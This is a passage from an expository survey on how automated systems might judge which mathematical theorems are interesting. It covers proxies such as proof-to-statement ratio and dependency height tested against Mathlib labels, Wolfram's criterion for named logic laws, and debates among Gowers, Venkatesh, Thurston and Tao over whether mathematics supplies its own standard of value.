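The systems reward quite different things, and the mathematics they recover is elementary in every case.

| System | What it rewards | Domain | How people tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ota and colleagues | General theorems that the network cannot reliably prove again | Propositional logic | 9 of 30 textbook laws found; stored theorems helped language models |
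| Kasriel and colleagues | Theorems that later proofs reuse and that make proofs likelier | Arithmetic, propositional logic, group theory | Counts of use and a language model's verdict |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | Items that a measure evolved on human concepts scores highly | Elementary number theory, a 27-element field | About 24 of 180 and 11 of 67 known items per run |

Unlike all three, the ratio Patel and colleagues use depends only on a theorem's own statement and proof, not on what else is in the library.

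In two of these domains, a computer can determine what is true without finding proofs. A formula of propositional logic with three letters has only eight combinations of truth values to check, so a computer could list the short theorems in order of length and soon reach most of Kleene's laws. A law about pairs of elements in the 27-element field has 729 cases to check. Elementary number theory is much richer, since it contains Goldbach's conjecture, but the runs there seldom got far beyond definitions. The program had trouble finding the conjectures on the list. In the finite field, it defined the sum of three copies of an element but did not form the statement that this sum is always zero.

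Rediscovering elementary concepts is weak evidence of taste, because they are close to the starting point and any search that tries simple things first will find many of them. From the successor start, the search found 8.23 known items using comprehensibility, which does little more than favor simple constructions, and 10.23 using the best evolved measures. The gap is much wider when the program starts with arithmetic, so the evolved measures capture something besides simplicity.

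Primality is a harder test. Most of the more advanced items on the number theory list depend on it, so a program with good taste should prioritise the primes. When FERMAT's runs did reach the primes, the graph was already so large that the valuable moves involving them were hard to find among all the others.

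## Tests of the proxies against what mathematicians single out

A stricter test than rediscovery is to rank existing theorems by the proxy and compare the top-ranked ones with those that mathematicians name, list or mark as important.

### The named laws of logic

Stephen Wolfram made this comparison for elementary logic in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He listed the theorems as equations in order of increasing complexity and highlighted the 14 that typical textbooks name. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", these include a ∧ a = a (idempotence), a ∧ b = b ∧ a (commutativity) and a ∧ (a ∨ b) = a (absorption). He then looked for the theorems that do not follow from anything earlier in the list. For example, a ∧ (a ∧ a) = a is not one of them, because it follows from applying idempotence twice.

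Thirteen theorems pass, and textbooks name all of them. The one named law that fails is

a ∨ (b ∧ c) = (a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ c)

which follows from the other distributive law, a ∧ (b ∨ c) = (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c), together with simpler laws. Starting from the right-hand side, and reordering terms where necessary:

1. The other distributive law gives ((a ∨ b) ∧ a) ∨ ((a ∨ b) ∧ c).
2. Absorption turns the part before the middle ∨ into a, which leaves a ∨ ((a ∨ b) ∧ c).
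3. The other distributive law gives a ∨ ((a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c)).
4. Regrouping and absorbing a ∧ c leaves a ∨ (b ∧ c).

The two distributive laws are at positions 2,813 and 2,814 in the list. They are mirror images, so the one that fails probably does so only because it comes later.

Wolfram's criterion matches the textbook laws very well. It selects 13 of more than 2,800 theorems, and all 13 are textbook laws, whereas the program of Ota and colleagues found nine textbook laws among tens of thousands of theorems. Scoring each theorem 1 if Wolfram's criterion selects it and 0 otherwise would give an AUROC of about 0.96.

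Wolfram considers whether the choice of named laws is purely a matter of history, and concludes that they are the simplest statements of new information. But history may still explain part of the match. Wolfram notes elsewhere in the book that by around 1900 logicians were publishing explicit axiom systems for this algebra, and these often included most of the 14 laws. People tend to choose axioms that are simple and don't follow from one another, which is close to what the criterion measures, so the laws may have names because they were once axioms. But the logicians used taste in picking those axioms, and the criterion does seem to recover that taste.

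Wolfram repeated the exercise with logic written in terms of Nand, a single operation meaning "not both". Six theorems pass, the last at position 539. Wolfram thinks the selection agrees rather well with the judgments a person might make, but these theorems have no traditional names in textbooks, so there is nothing to check his opinion against.

Wolfram himself points out a serious limit of the criterion. The six Nand theorems form a complete axiom system, so every later theorem follows from them and none can pass. In any subject with finitely many axioms, only finitely many theorems can pass, and nearly everything that mathematicians have proved since Euclid would fail.

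Wolfram therefore suggests that a theorem might also be interesting if it follows from simpler ones only by a long proof. This would include the missing distributive law, whose proof seems to be much longer than those of other theorems its size. But it would also include the dull statements with enormous proofs that make the proof-to-statement ratio a poor measure of interest, and the selection would depend on the axioms. Wolfram used an automated prover to look for short proofs in eight axiom systems for Nand. The shortest proof it found of the commutative law has 1 step in some of the systems and 119 in another.

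### Three human labels in Mathlib

Gangloff runs a much larger test on 237,115 hand-written theorems from Mathlib. Three groups of people single out theorems there in different ways:

- Contributors mark 3,205 theorems as main results in the documentation at the top of a file.
- Curators put 414 theorems on lists, which include a well-known list of 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
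- The community gives names to 1,684 theorems, such as "the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality", and contributors record the name in a comment.

These three labels barely overlap. For any two of them, between 3% and 10% of the theorems with either label have both. A score that does well on all three is therefore unlikely to do so because of a quirk in one label.

Gangloff measures 15 features of each theorem that are available as soon as it is proved. They include the length of the statement, the number of hypotheses, the proof-to-statement ratio (the proof's length relative to the statement's), the dependency height, and the variety of mathematical areas the proof draws on. Gangloff converts each measurement to a percentile within the theorem's area, because proofs may be longer in some areas than in others. Logistic regression then gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted values. Gangloff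 fits the weights on some files and uses them to rank the theorems in others.

Another set of features measures the theorem's later use: how many proofs use it, how widely those proofs are spread across areas, its PageRank, and the space the library saves by storing it, calculated with a variant of the savings formula.

Gangloff also used a 32-billion-parameter language model to rate each theorem from 0 (a routine technical lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark), giving the model the theorem's statement but not its name.

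The table gives the AUROC of each predictor, calculated within each area of mathematics and then averaged.

| Predictor | Marked as main results | Put on lists | Given names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Proof-to-statement ratio | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Later usage | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features known once a result is proved | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
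| Language model shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |

### How the single proxies did

The ratio and the dependency height both perform well above chance on all three labels, and neither uses human judgment. This is the best evidence so far that an intrinsic proxy can recover part of mathematical taste. It also shows that counterexamples to the ratio, such as Euclid's theorem, which has a short proof, are not typical of Mathlib.

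However, people had already filtered the theorems in this test. No contributor would want a long series of statements like Con(10¹⁰⁰) in Mathlib, so the score of 0.685 is weak evidence of how the ratio would perform as a goal.

An AUROC of about 0.7 is also of limited use for selection. In an area with 10,000 unmarked theorems, a typical main result will have about 3,150 of them ranked above it if the ratio does as well there as it does on average. Dependency height reduces this to 2,750 and the full set of features to 2,170. A mathematician reading down any of these rankings would have to get through many routine lemmas to reach a typical main result.

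The compression family does about as well as dependency height. Aksenov and colleagues left a comparison of their scores with human judgments for future work, and Gangloff supplies part of it. Unwrapped length has an AUROC of 0.723 for main results, 0.711 for lists and 0.718 for names, and its ranking of theorems has a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by dependency height. Gangloff's features did not include reductive compression, which is unwrapped length divided by wrapped length. It would probably give similar results, because unwrapped lengths in Mathlib vary by about a hundred orders of magnitude and wrapped lengths vary far less.

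Reuse did worst, even though the usage row combines several features with weights fitted to the human labels, an advantage the ratio and the height lack. When Gangloff added usage to the features known at the time of proof, the AUROC changed by 0.000 for main results, 0.003 for lists and −0.001 for names. This fits the Mathlib network study, in which the most cited items were largely technical machinery.

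Reuse might have done poorly because the test counts the wrong uses. Contributors usually write a file's documentation along with the file, before anyone else has had much chance to use its theorems. Theorem names and lists of famous theorems reflect centuries of use in papers and classrooms, while Mathlib is a young library that covers only part of mathematics. Still, the poor result bears on the proxy as proposed, because a program exploring mathematics could count uses only in its own library.

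### Difficulty and surprise

To measure difficulty, Gangloff gave an automated prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 32 attempts at each of 8,539 theorems. The prover solved 38.1% of randomly chosen theorems at least once, but only 8.2% of those people had singled out. So the theorems people value tend to be harder.

Much of this difference comes from size, though. Among unlabelled theorems from the same file or area with statements of similar length, the prover solved 17.5%. If we score theorems only by whether the prover ever succeeded, these rates give an AUROC of about 0.65 against random theorems and about 0.55 against the matched ones. Gangloff reports 0.53 to 0.56 for difficulty alone. Difficulty takes 32 attempts per theorem to measure, but it adds only about 0.01 to the AUROC of features computed from the library's dependency network and is mostly redundant with proof size.

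The experiment suggests that a theorem's difficulty for a particular prover adds little to what one can already learn from the proof. But it doesn't quite test the rule that Minimo and STP follow, since it counts a theorem that the prover never solves as maximally difficult, whereas those systems would give it no reward. A different prover might also have found different theorems hard.

Gangloff also tried to detect proofs that need an unusual idea by giving the prover up to three specific lemmas from the human proof as hints. The theory was that these hints would make a theorem much easier to prove if it needed a non-routine ingredient. They raised the success rate from 7.3% to 15.9% for theorems that people had singled out, and from 13.4% to 23.6% for matched ones. These gains are too similar to tell the two groups apart.

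On two of the three labels, the theorems that mathematicians single out tended to be less surprising. The surprise score, which is how improbable a statement is under a general language model, had an AUROC of 0.491 for main results, 0.298 for lists and 0.295 for names. A value below 0.5 means that the singled-out theorem tends to score lower, so the named theorem was the less surprising one in about 70% of pairs. This may not contradict the suggestion that valuable theorems should be surprising, because the model's training data presumably included many versions of the famous theorems. A model trained on today's textbooks may assign a high probability to a statement that astonished mathematicians in 1850.

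### Definitions

Contributors also mark 2,735 of Mathlib's 43,306 hand-written definitions as main definitions, and for these the pattern is reversed. Later usage has an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.609 for the features available when someone writes the definition and 0.549 for the language model. Gangloff also applied weights learned from theorems to definitions and got 0.522, barely better than guessing.

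Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible. This makes sense, because a definition has no proof to be long or deep. Anyone can define a "curious" number as one more than a multiple of 17, and the only way to find out whether the concept is worth having is to see what it helps prove.

If so, a program will have trouble judging its own definitions when it makes them. Gangloff checked this against the history of 7,577 definitions that were in Mathlib in July 2024. Once the current number of uses was known, the form of a definition added nothing to predictions of its later use. Gangloff suggests keeping new definitions provisionally and judging them by how the program later uses them. A reuse score would be reasonable for this purpose.

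Usage may agree with main definitions partly because of how contributors organize files. A contributor who writes a file about prime ideals, for example, will list "prime ideal" as its main definition, and most theorems in the file will mention it. The best available predictor also has a modest AUROC of 0.677.

### Choosing between versions of a theorem

The theorems in these comparisons are mostly quite different, but a program that makes conjectures also has to choose between close variants. For example, STP proposed an inequality that was weaker than it needed to be and a sum with an unnecessary assumption.

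Gangloff tests this with 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. A language model wrote duller versions of each: special cases, weaker statements, generalisations and trivial variants. For Euclid's theorem, for example, it might write that there are infinitely many odd primes, or at least a thousand primes. Lean checked that the variants made sense, and an automated prover proved those it could. This left groups with a median of six candidates, including the original theorem.

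A random choice would pick the real theorem in 21% of groups. The features with weights fitted for this task picked it in 55%. Most of the improvement over chance came from features that measure how surprising a statement is given the text just before it in the file. Authors write that text to lead up to the theorem they have chosen, so these features reveal the answer. Without them, the figure fell to 33%.

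Even 33% overstates how well the features work, because the weights were partly fitted to patterns in the writing of the language model that produced the variants. Gangloff removed the features that count a theorem's arguments, refitted the weights with one type of variant left out, and tested them on that type. The weights scored the real theorem higher in 55% of pairs with a weaker statement and 56% of pairs with a generalisation, where guessing would give 50%. They usually scored special cases above the real theorem, which came out ahead in only 16% of those pairs.

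So these features can distinguish a main theorem from a minor lemma, but they barely help in deciding how general the theorem should be. That decision is a large part of mathematical taste, and an exploring program would face it constantly.

### Two kinds of named result

Gangloff repeated the test on two other formal libraries: Metamath's main library, which has 28,229 theorems, and the library of the proof assistant HOL Light, which has 34,259. Only five features could be measured in all three libraries: statement length, number of hypotheses, proof-to-statement ratio, dependency height and variety of areas. The table compares two sets of weights, one learned from the three Mathlib labels together and the other from the library being tested.

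| Results singled out | Metamath, Mathlib's weights | Metamath, own weights | HOL Light, Mathlib's weights | HOL Light, own weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 100 famous theorems | 0.769 | 0.778 | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| Named after a person | 0.672 | 0.654 | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| Other names | 0.416 | 0.583 | 0.536 | 0.741 |

For famous theorems and theorems named after people, the Mathlib weights transfer well to both other libraries. In all three, a theorem is more likely to be in these groups if its proof is long compared with its statement and if it builds on a long chain of earlier results. The libraries use different logics and mostly have different contributors, so the result is less likely to be an accident of how people write Lean. Some of the HOL Light figures are based on very few theorems (27 on the famous list and 55 named after people).

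In Metamath, however, Mathlib's weights rank results with other names below ordinary theorems. Most of these results are elementary laws, such as the commutative law. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.584, about as good as the weights fitted to Metamath itself.

These are the sort of laws that Wolfram studied. Of his 14, only de Morgan's law is named after a person. His criterion selects short statements that do not follow from anything simpler, so it favors the basic laws of a subject. The ratio and the dependency height favor advanced results, which have long proofs and build on long chains of earlier results. An axiom needs no proof and has a dependency height of zero, so a ranking by height would put the commutative law last in any system that assumes it. Wolfram's original criterion would exclude Sylow's theorems, which are important results about finite groups, because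 they follow from the axioms of group theory and set theory.

Any score that simply increases with proof length or height is therefore unlikely to recover both kinds of name. Wolfram's amended criterion comes closer because it accepts a theorem that either is underivable or needs a long proof. Nobody seems to have tested it on a large library, which would require deciding how long a proof must be to qualify.

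### Ordinary papers

Most mathematics is not formalized, so Gangloff also looked at 20,144 research papers from 2010 to 2018. Gangloff counted a result as singled out if the paper stated it in the introduction, and compared it with results left for later in the same paper.

The features did much worse than in Mathlib. The AUROC was 0.529 for those that describe the statement and 0.626 for those that describe the proof. The length of the chain of results within the paper reached 0.620 by itself, and the language model reached 0.669. Gangloff points out that informal proofs leave most of their dependencies unstated, so several of the best features from Mathlib are missing. Picking out the main theorem from the other theorems and propositions in one paper is also harder than picking it out from many small lemmas.

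Later citations showed a similar pattern. In 4,244 papers, other people's work had cited some results by number but not others. The features predicted which ones were cited with an AUROC of 0.569, and the language model with 0.591. Using only whether the authors had stated a result in the introduction and whether they had called it a theorem, a proposition or a lemma gave 0.625. At least for published papers, how authors present their results still seems to be a better guide than measurements of their proofs.

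A language model might do well just because the papers were in its training data, so Gangloff ran the test on 1,418 papers that appeared after the models' release. The scores rose to 0.702 for the judge and 0.590 for the features, probably because the newer files were more complete. This is good evidence that memorisation of particular papers does not explain the results, though it doesn't rule out a general familiarity with what authors tend to emphasise.

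### How much weight the study can bear

*What makes a theorem interesting?* is a single-author preprint, and nobody has yet published an independent replication. Its labels also reflect factors other than interest. A theorem may be on a curriculum because it is easy to teach, and it may have a name because its discoverer was famous or found it first.

Dependency height may do well partly because of how people write files. A contributor normally proves lemmas first and then uses them to prove the main result, so the main result tends to have the longest chain beneath it, whatever the subject. A worthless theorem with ten lemmas leading up to it would score just as high. Gangloff found that a theorem's position in its file adds at most 0.01 to the AUROC, but this only shows that position adds little once features such as height are included.

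More importantly for the question of intrinsic proxies, the best scores in Gangloff's first table depend on human judgment. The weights in the row for all features were fitted to human choices, and some of the features come from language models trained on human writing. The judge also learned from human writing. The ratio and the height are the only scores in the table that a program could compute without learning anything from people, and the combined features beat them by 0.06 to 0.17.

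Mathematicians, at least those who write and publish, seem to share a common taste that a proxy could approximate. Gangloff fitted one shared set of weights to all three Mathlib labels and found that it kept between 91% and 99% of the above-chance signal that separate weights would give. Giving each area of Mathlib its own weights made the predictions slightly worse. Individual authors differ, and in a sample of 500 prolific ones the differences were stable from one half of an author's papers to the other, but they were small.

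### Asking people directly

Labels in a library record what people did but not why, so another approach is to ask people directly. For *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) recruited 63 people through the online platform Prolific and had each rate ten problems for interest and difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100. The problems came from a set of 18, mostly taken or adapted from American school competitions. Participants had to think about each problem for at least a minute before rating it. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

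The squared correlation between the average human rating and a model's average rating ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across models. When Mishra and colleagues split the human ratings into random halves, the squared correlation between the halves was 0.72, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the sample of problems is tiny and includes "What is 28 + 13?". It is easy to guess that this problem would be rated near the bottom, and a few such predictable ratings can raise a correlation a lot. Most models also failed to reproduce how much people disagreed about individual problems.

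The comparison between interest and difficulty bears more directly on the proxies. For a typical participant, the squared correlation between the two ratings was 0.47 (a correlation of nearly 0.7). People evidently tend to find harder problems more interesting, but difficulty leaves about half of the variation in interest unexplained. For the reasoning models, the figure was about 0.9 or higher. A program that used one of them to judge interest might in effect reward difficulty without its designers intending it.

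Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 school students competing at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The reasons the students chose most often for finding a problem interesting were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needed no sophisticated techniques or theorems, and an elegant solution. A solution without sophisticated theorems will usually have a low dependency height, so this preference conflicts with the best single proxy in Mathlib. But Olympiad problems are supposed to have elementary solutions, and research mathematicians might well answer differently.

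A last experiment raises a doubt about all the tests on existing mathematics. Language models wrote new competition problems, and people rated the valid ones. The highest correlation between a model's ratings and the human ratings was 0.336, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero and is far below the correlations for problems written by people. A judge that does well on human mathematics may therefore do badly on machine-made mathematics. A computed score could easily have the same weakness, as Gangloff's trouble with machine-written variants suggests.

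### Geometry and its experts

Geometry programs can generate many true statements from a single diagram, so researchers have been trying to filter them for some time. Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024), in *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, collect the filters in use. They include the number of inferences in a theorem's derivation, the number of symbols in its statement, and its contribution to the proofs of other interesting theorems. Quaresma and colleagues describe these filters as speculative and still needing validation.

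They also prove that no algorithm can determine, for every theorem-producing program, whether it will ever produce an interesting theorem. They take this to mean that finding interesting theorems must be left to rules of thumb, but the proof does not support so strong a conclusion. It follows from Henry Rice's general theorem about programs, which applies to almost any property of what a program outputs, including whether it ever outputs a theorem with exactly seven symbols. Counting the symbols in a given theorem is still easy. The result likewise leaves open whether a program can score a given theorem for interest.

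Their practical proposal was to ask experts what makes a geometric theorem interesting. According to Gangloff, Quaresma and Graziani published such a survey in 2026 and report six dimensions: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance.

Some of these have obvious counterparts among the proxies. Statement length is a rough measure of simplicity, dependency height might stand in for conceptual depth, and reuse count for usefulness. The match is loose, though, since a long chain of lemmas can be conceptually shallow, and Mathlib's most reused facts are seldom what an expert would call useful theorems. Historical relevance has no counterpart. Mathematicians value Fermat's Last Theorem partly because it went unproved for more than 350 years, and that fact doesn't appear in the statement, the proof or the theorems it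 depends on. Gangloff suggests adding a feature for how long a problem had been open, which a program could look up in a database of open problems, but the database would be a record of what people had found worth asking.

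## Arguments over whether mathematics supplies its own standard of value

A score can agree with mathematicians without anyone knowing why, as dependency height does in Mathlib. The score may reflect features of mathematics that any able explorer would come to value, or only the habits of the people who wrote the library. A program that explores mathematics humans have not developed can rely on the score only if the score reflects those features, because the habits give little guidance there.

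### Can a program prove well without taste?

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist who works on automated proof, argues that a program unable to tell interesting statements from boring ones will be "extremely limited in what it can prove". He is responding to some people's expectation that computers will be good at proving statements but lack any aesthetic sense, so that humans will have to tell them what to prove. His argument appears in *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?*, the Fields Institute's abstract for a talk he gave at a 2022 symposium in Toronto.

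If a proof search has 10 options at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 steps. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest finding some of the intermediate statements first. A prover that correctly guessed every tenth statement of the proof could fill the ten gaps separately, searching about 10¹⁰ sequences for each, or 10¹¹ in all. But almost all true statements are useless as intermediate steps, so a prover that could not recognise promising ones would gain very little.

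Choosing stepping stones takes judgment, but perhaps only judgment about a particular goal. The number theorist Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields Medallist, illustrates the difference in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* (2025) by comparing his own solution to an Olympiad problem with one by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program. The problem asks for all positive whole numbers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large n. The only answer is a = b = 1.

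The key step in AlphaProof's proof is to consider remainders on division by ab + 1. For some arbitrarily large values of n, aⁿ leaves the same remainder as −b, and bⁿ the same remainder as −a, so ab + 1 divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a. Since the greatest common divisor of these two numbers is the same for all large n, ab + 1 divides both of them for every large n. For some of these n, aⁿ and bⁿ leave remainder 1, so ab + 1 divides both b + 1 and a + 1. This is possible only if a and b are both 1.

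Venkatesh started instead with remainders on division by a prime, and reached ab + 1 after some algebra. He doesn't know why AlphaProof tried ab + 1, and wonders whether it in effect tested many divisors to see which one simplified the problem. The number ab + 1 was an excellent choice here but has no special importance elsewhere, whereas arithmetic modulo a prime is useful throughout number theory. A prover could therefore be very good at finding what a given problem needs without identifying which ideas are worth naming.

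Gowers could reply that a prover with many goals and limited memory has to keep the ideas that help with most of its goals. This would give it something much closer to general taste, but that taste would depend on the goals. Venkatesh describes how people's taste depends on their goals in the same way. Numerical analysts often factor a matrix A as QR, where Q preserves lengths and angles and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Multiplying the factors in the opposite order, factoring the result and repeating usually leads to a matrix with the eigenvalues of A on its diagonal. Few of the pure mathematicians Venkatesh asked knew this method. They learn the same factorization as a theorem about choosing perpendicular axes, which gives no obvious reason to multiply Q and R in reverse order.

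Venkatesh traces the difference to each field's goals. Pure mathematicians prefer operations that work for any system of numbers with the usual arithmetic, while numerical analysts want operations on real numbers that do not magnify small errors. Both groups are good at proving things, so proving ability does not seem to determine a single taste. Barkeshli and colleagues make a similar point about Mikhail Gromov and Pierre Deligne, whom they consider comparably powerful mathematicians but whose methods and results hardly overlap.

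Evidence from today's strongest provers can't settle the question, because most are language models that learned from human writing both how to prove theorems and which theorems people admire. Finding both abilities in such a model would not show that one requires the other.

Gowers also argues that interest is partly objective because it is related to how a statement fits into existing mathematical knowledge. A seminar abstract from the Collège de France, where Gowers holds a chair, makes the broader claim that value judgments reflect properties of the network of all well-formed mathematical statements. These two versions are quite different. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that a theorem might stand out among all provable statements, stand out only within the mathematics that people have built, or owe its importance to social causes. If interest comes from fitting into existing knowledge,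 it can be objective and still depend on what earlier mathematicians chose to study.

### Value as the judgment of a community

Gowers was responding to Venkatesh's 2021 essay, *Some thoughts on automation and mathematical research*. Peter Woit's blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* describes the essay's opening thought experiment. A program called ℵ(0) teaches itself school and university mathematics, works through the exercises in a large series of graduate textbooks, and becomes available to every mathematician the next morning. Venkatesh asks what happens over the following decade. According to the abstract of *Tacit knowledge and partial automation in mathematics*, another talk at the Fields Institute symposium, his essay draws attention to how mathematicians negotiate the value of results and reach a consensus. The speaker planned to show that these valuations have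 changed over time and differ between groups.

Gowers notes that Venkatesh also connects interest with objective features of how a statement fits into mathematical knowledge. They may therefore disagree mainly about how much those features leave for people to decide.

In his 2025 essay, Venkatesh emphasises how much axioms leave to human choice. He quotes Edward Huntington, who studied axioms for the algebra of logic in the early twentieth century. Huntington observed that the axioms determine that a(b ∨ c) equals ab ∨ ac, but don't require anyone to ask what it equals. They also don't explain why anyone gave the combination (a′b′)′, which means "not both not-a and not-b", the name a ∨ b. Huntington thought the choice of axioms was also a matter of human will.

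Another of Venkatesh's examples shows what can happen when a program works without human preferences. William McCune used an automated prover called OTTER to show that a single equation defines a group:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

Anyone who preferred fewer axioms would choose McCune's equation over the three or four axioms in a textbook, but Venkatesh says he could never use it in his teaching. The machine's proof takes about thirty lines, and it is very hard to see how each line follows from the one before. Splitting it into smaller steps would make each step clearer but the whole proof unmanageably long. The equation is a good counterexample to counting axioms as a measure of interest, but a weaker one to the other proxies, because it might well score worse than the textbook axioms if proof length also counted.

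Taste can also depend on the available tools. In the nineteenth century, Heinrich Weber built much of his theory of elliptic modular functions on a set of three related functions. Mathematicians now usually work with a single function, j. The modern choice is more elegant, but Weber's functions often have simpler values. At √−11, one of them is a root of x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2, while j is a root of a cubic whose last coefficient has 15 digits. Simpler values were a great help in calculating by hand, but Venkatesh remarks that they matter little to someone with a computer.

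In 1952, Kurt Heegner used Weber's functions to solve a famous problem of Gauss, but mathematicians disregarded the proof until after his death. Venkatesh suggests that this was partly because Weber's explicit style had gone out of fashion, though imprecisions in Weber's work and Heegner's position as an outsider also played a part. The episode shows how much a proof's reception depends on the community. But mathematicians later decided that they had been wrong about Heegner, which counts against the idea that value is simply whatever the community says it is.

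Ideas from distant fields also sometimes match. Mathematicians and physicists independently discovered that certain groups of continuous symmetries come in pairs. Such matches would be surprising if taste were only local custom. Venkatesh offers several possible explanations, including the unity of the world, the connectedness of mathematical culture and the limits of our minds. Programs not trained on human mathematics could help to distinguish between these explanations, but so far they have produced little beyond elementary mathematics.

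### Understanding as the aim

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston proposed asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, instead of how they prove theorems. He thought they should be judged by their contribution to this understanding, which a list of theorems leaves out. He thought people were unhappy with the computer proof of the four colour theorem because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that doubts about its truth had little to do with the controversy.

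As a young man, Thurston proved many results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a few years other people were leaving the subject. He came to believe that his colleagues had wanted to understand foliations, and that he had mostly given them answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others think about them as he did.

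Thurston also listed many ways of thinking about the derivative, including as a rate of change, the slope of a tangent, and what one sees under an ever more powerful microscope. A formal library needs only one definition, and the others can be proved equivalent to it. Thurston thought the differences mattered because each way of thinking helps people see different things. An intrinsic proxy cannot register a new way of thinking unless that way of thinking changes the statements, the proofs or the links between them.

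AI has made this view more pressing. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and understanding its real product. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports Venkatesh's worry that mathematicians may lose direct experience of understanding as AI becomes more powerful.

If Thurston is right that mathematics aims at human understanding, proof-based scores can still be useful as indirect evidence. People understand proofs partly by dividing them into reusable pieces, which is also how compression works. But the four colour theorem is short to state and very hard to prove, so it would score highly on the proof-to-statement ratio whether or not anyone understood the proof.

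### Many kinds of good mathematics

Terence Tao's essay *What is good mathematics?* (2007) casts doubt on the idea that a single score could be enough to judge mathematics. Tao lists about twenty qualities that make mathematics good, including solving a major problem, inventing a technique, unifying earlier results, explaining something well, and having an application. He considers the list incomplete and thinks mathematicians should not try to rank all mathematics by any one of these qualities.

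He also describes how a field can go wrong by pursuing one quality too far. It may keep refining and generalising results for their own sake and lose its direction, or keep finding shorter and more elegant proofs of classical theorems and discover nothing new. A program that rewarded only difficulty could easily lead to the first problem, and one that rewarded only shorter proofs could lead to the second.

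Tao's main example is Szemerédi's theorem, the result that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers also contains evenly spaced sequences of every finite length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23 for length four. Endre Szemerédi proved it in 1975 with an intricate combinatorial argument. Hillel Furstenberg then proved it using dynamical systems theory, and Gowers using a new form of Fourier analysis. Each proof led to further work, and their combined ideas helped Ben Green and Tao prove that the primes contain such sequences of every finite length.

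Much of the theorem's importance came from its different proofs, but a score attached to the statement would hardly change when someone found a second or third proof, unless the new proof was shorter. Tao doesn't conclude that quality is arbitrary, and suggests that the best mathematics belongs to a larger story and leads to more good mathematics of other kinds. A program might detect this by tracking the later work that builds on a result, but only after that work had been done.

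### Rewards from inside and outside

Barkeshli and colleagues take a position between Gowers and Thurston, since they allow for both objective structure and historical accident. They call a program's rewards extrinsic if someone specifies the goal in advance, as when a prover receives a theorem to prove, and intrinsic if the program generates its own goals. The simplest intrinsic reward is for reaching a new state, which works well in a maze but badly in mathematics, where most new statements are dull.

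Barkeshli and colleagues also consider a compromise: give the program a natural class of pure problems and let it develop whatever mathematics helps. One such class is Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers. The program would draw equations at random and earn a reward for finding the solutions, or for arguing convincingly that finding them is intrinsically hard. A theorem would then matter because it helped with many equations, and nobody would have to rate the theorem itself. Other candidates they mention are classifying all the structures that satisfy a set of axioms and finding out whether a simply defined set is empty, finite or infinite.

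Having a program learn from sampled Diophantine equations is an attractive idea, partly because the problems would not run out. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide for every Diophantine equation whether it has a solution. But someone still has to choose how to sample the equations. If most of them are hopeless or can be settled by a simple check of remainders, the program will learn little. If the sampling favours equations like those people have already studied, the selection again depends on human taste.

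Barkeshli and colleagues propose a thought experiment about how much mathematics itself determines what mathematicians develop. Two groups of mathematicians can consult an oracle that answers their questions, but the groups cannot communicate with each other. The experiment asks whether their mathematics would stay similar or grow increasingly different. One could run a crude version by starting isolated copies of a program from the same axioms, with different random choices, and comparing the libraries they build. Similar libraries would suggest a shared standard, although the similarity might come from the copies' shared design as well as from mathematics.

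They also consider what would follow if nobody could find a structural feature that distinguishes human mathematics. Mathematics might then be more like art or engineering, shaped by human minds and the physical world. To discover mathematics of our kind, AI systems would have to "first understand us", and to do so fully they might need to grow up in the same physical world.

### Where people come back in

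A designer can remove some of the human contribution to a system, usually at a price.

| What people supply | Example | A way to remove it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms and formal language | Bengio and Whitammer leave both to people | Generate many formal systems at random | Many would be trivial or contradictory, and someone must design the generator |
| Starting concepts | FERMAT's runs that begin with addition and multiplication | Begin with only zero, "add one" and equality | The best runs find about 10 known items instead of 24 |
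| Training tasks | DreamCoder's formulas from revision sheets | Let the system set its own problems | Conjectures such as Minimo's padded ones |
| Pre-trained models | The Lean prover that STP starts from | Begin with random parameters | So far, only elementary mathematics |
| Benchmarks | Textbook laws of logic | Test on randomly generated problems | No evidence about human taste |
| The proxy | Compression or reuse | No complete method known | Not applicable |

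People can also influence a system's design in less obvious ways. Bengio and Whitammer suggest that the small capacity of human working memory may help us form abstractions, and that a similar limit is worth testing in a program, so that each step combines only a few earlier statements. Such a limit might improve the program, but it could also make its mathematics more like human mathematics.

A benchmark has little influence on a system if researchers use it only once, after finishing the system. But they usually try several designs and keep the one that does best, which passes information from the benchmark into the system even if the system never trains on it. Picking one proxy out of 1,024 because it agrees best with Mathlib conveys at most 10 bits about the contributors' taste, while a language model trained on millions of documents can absorb far more.

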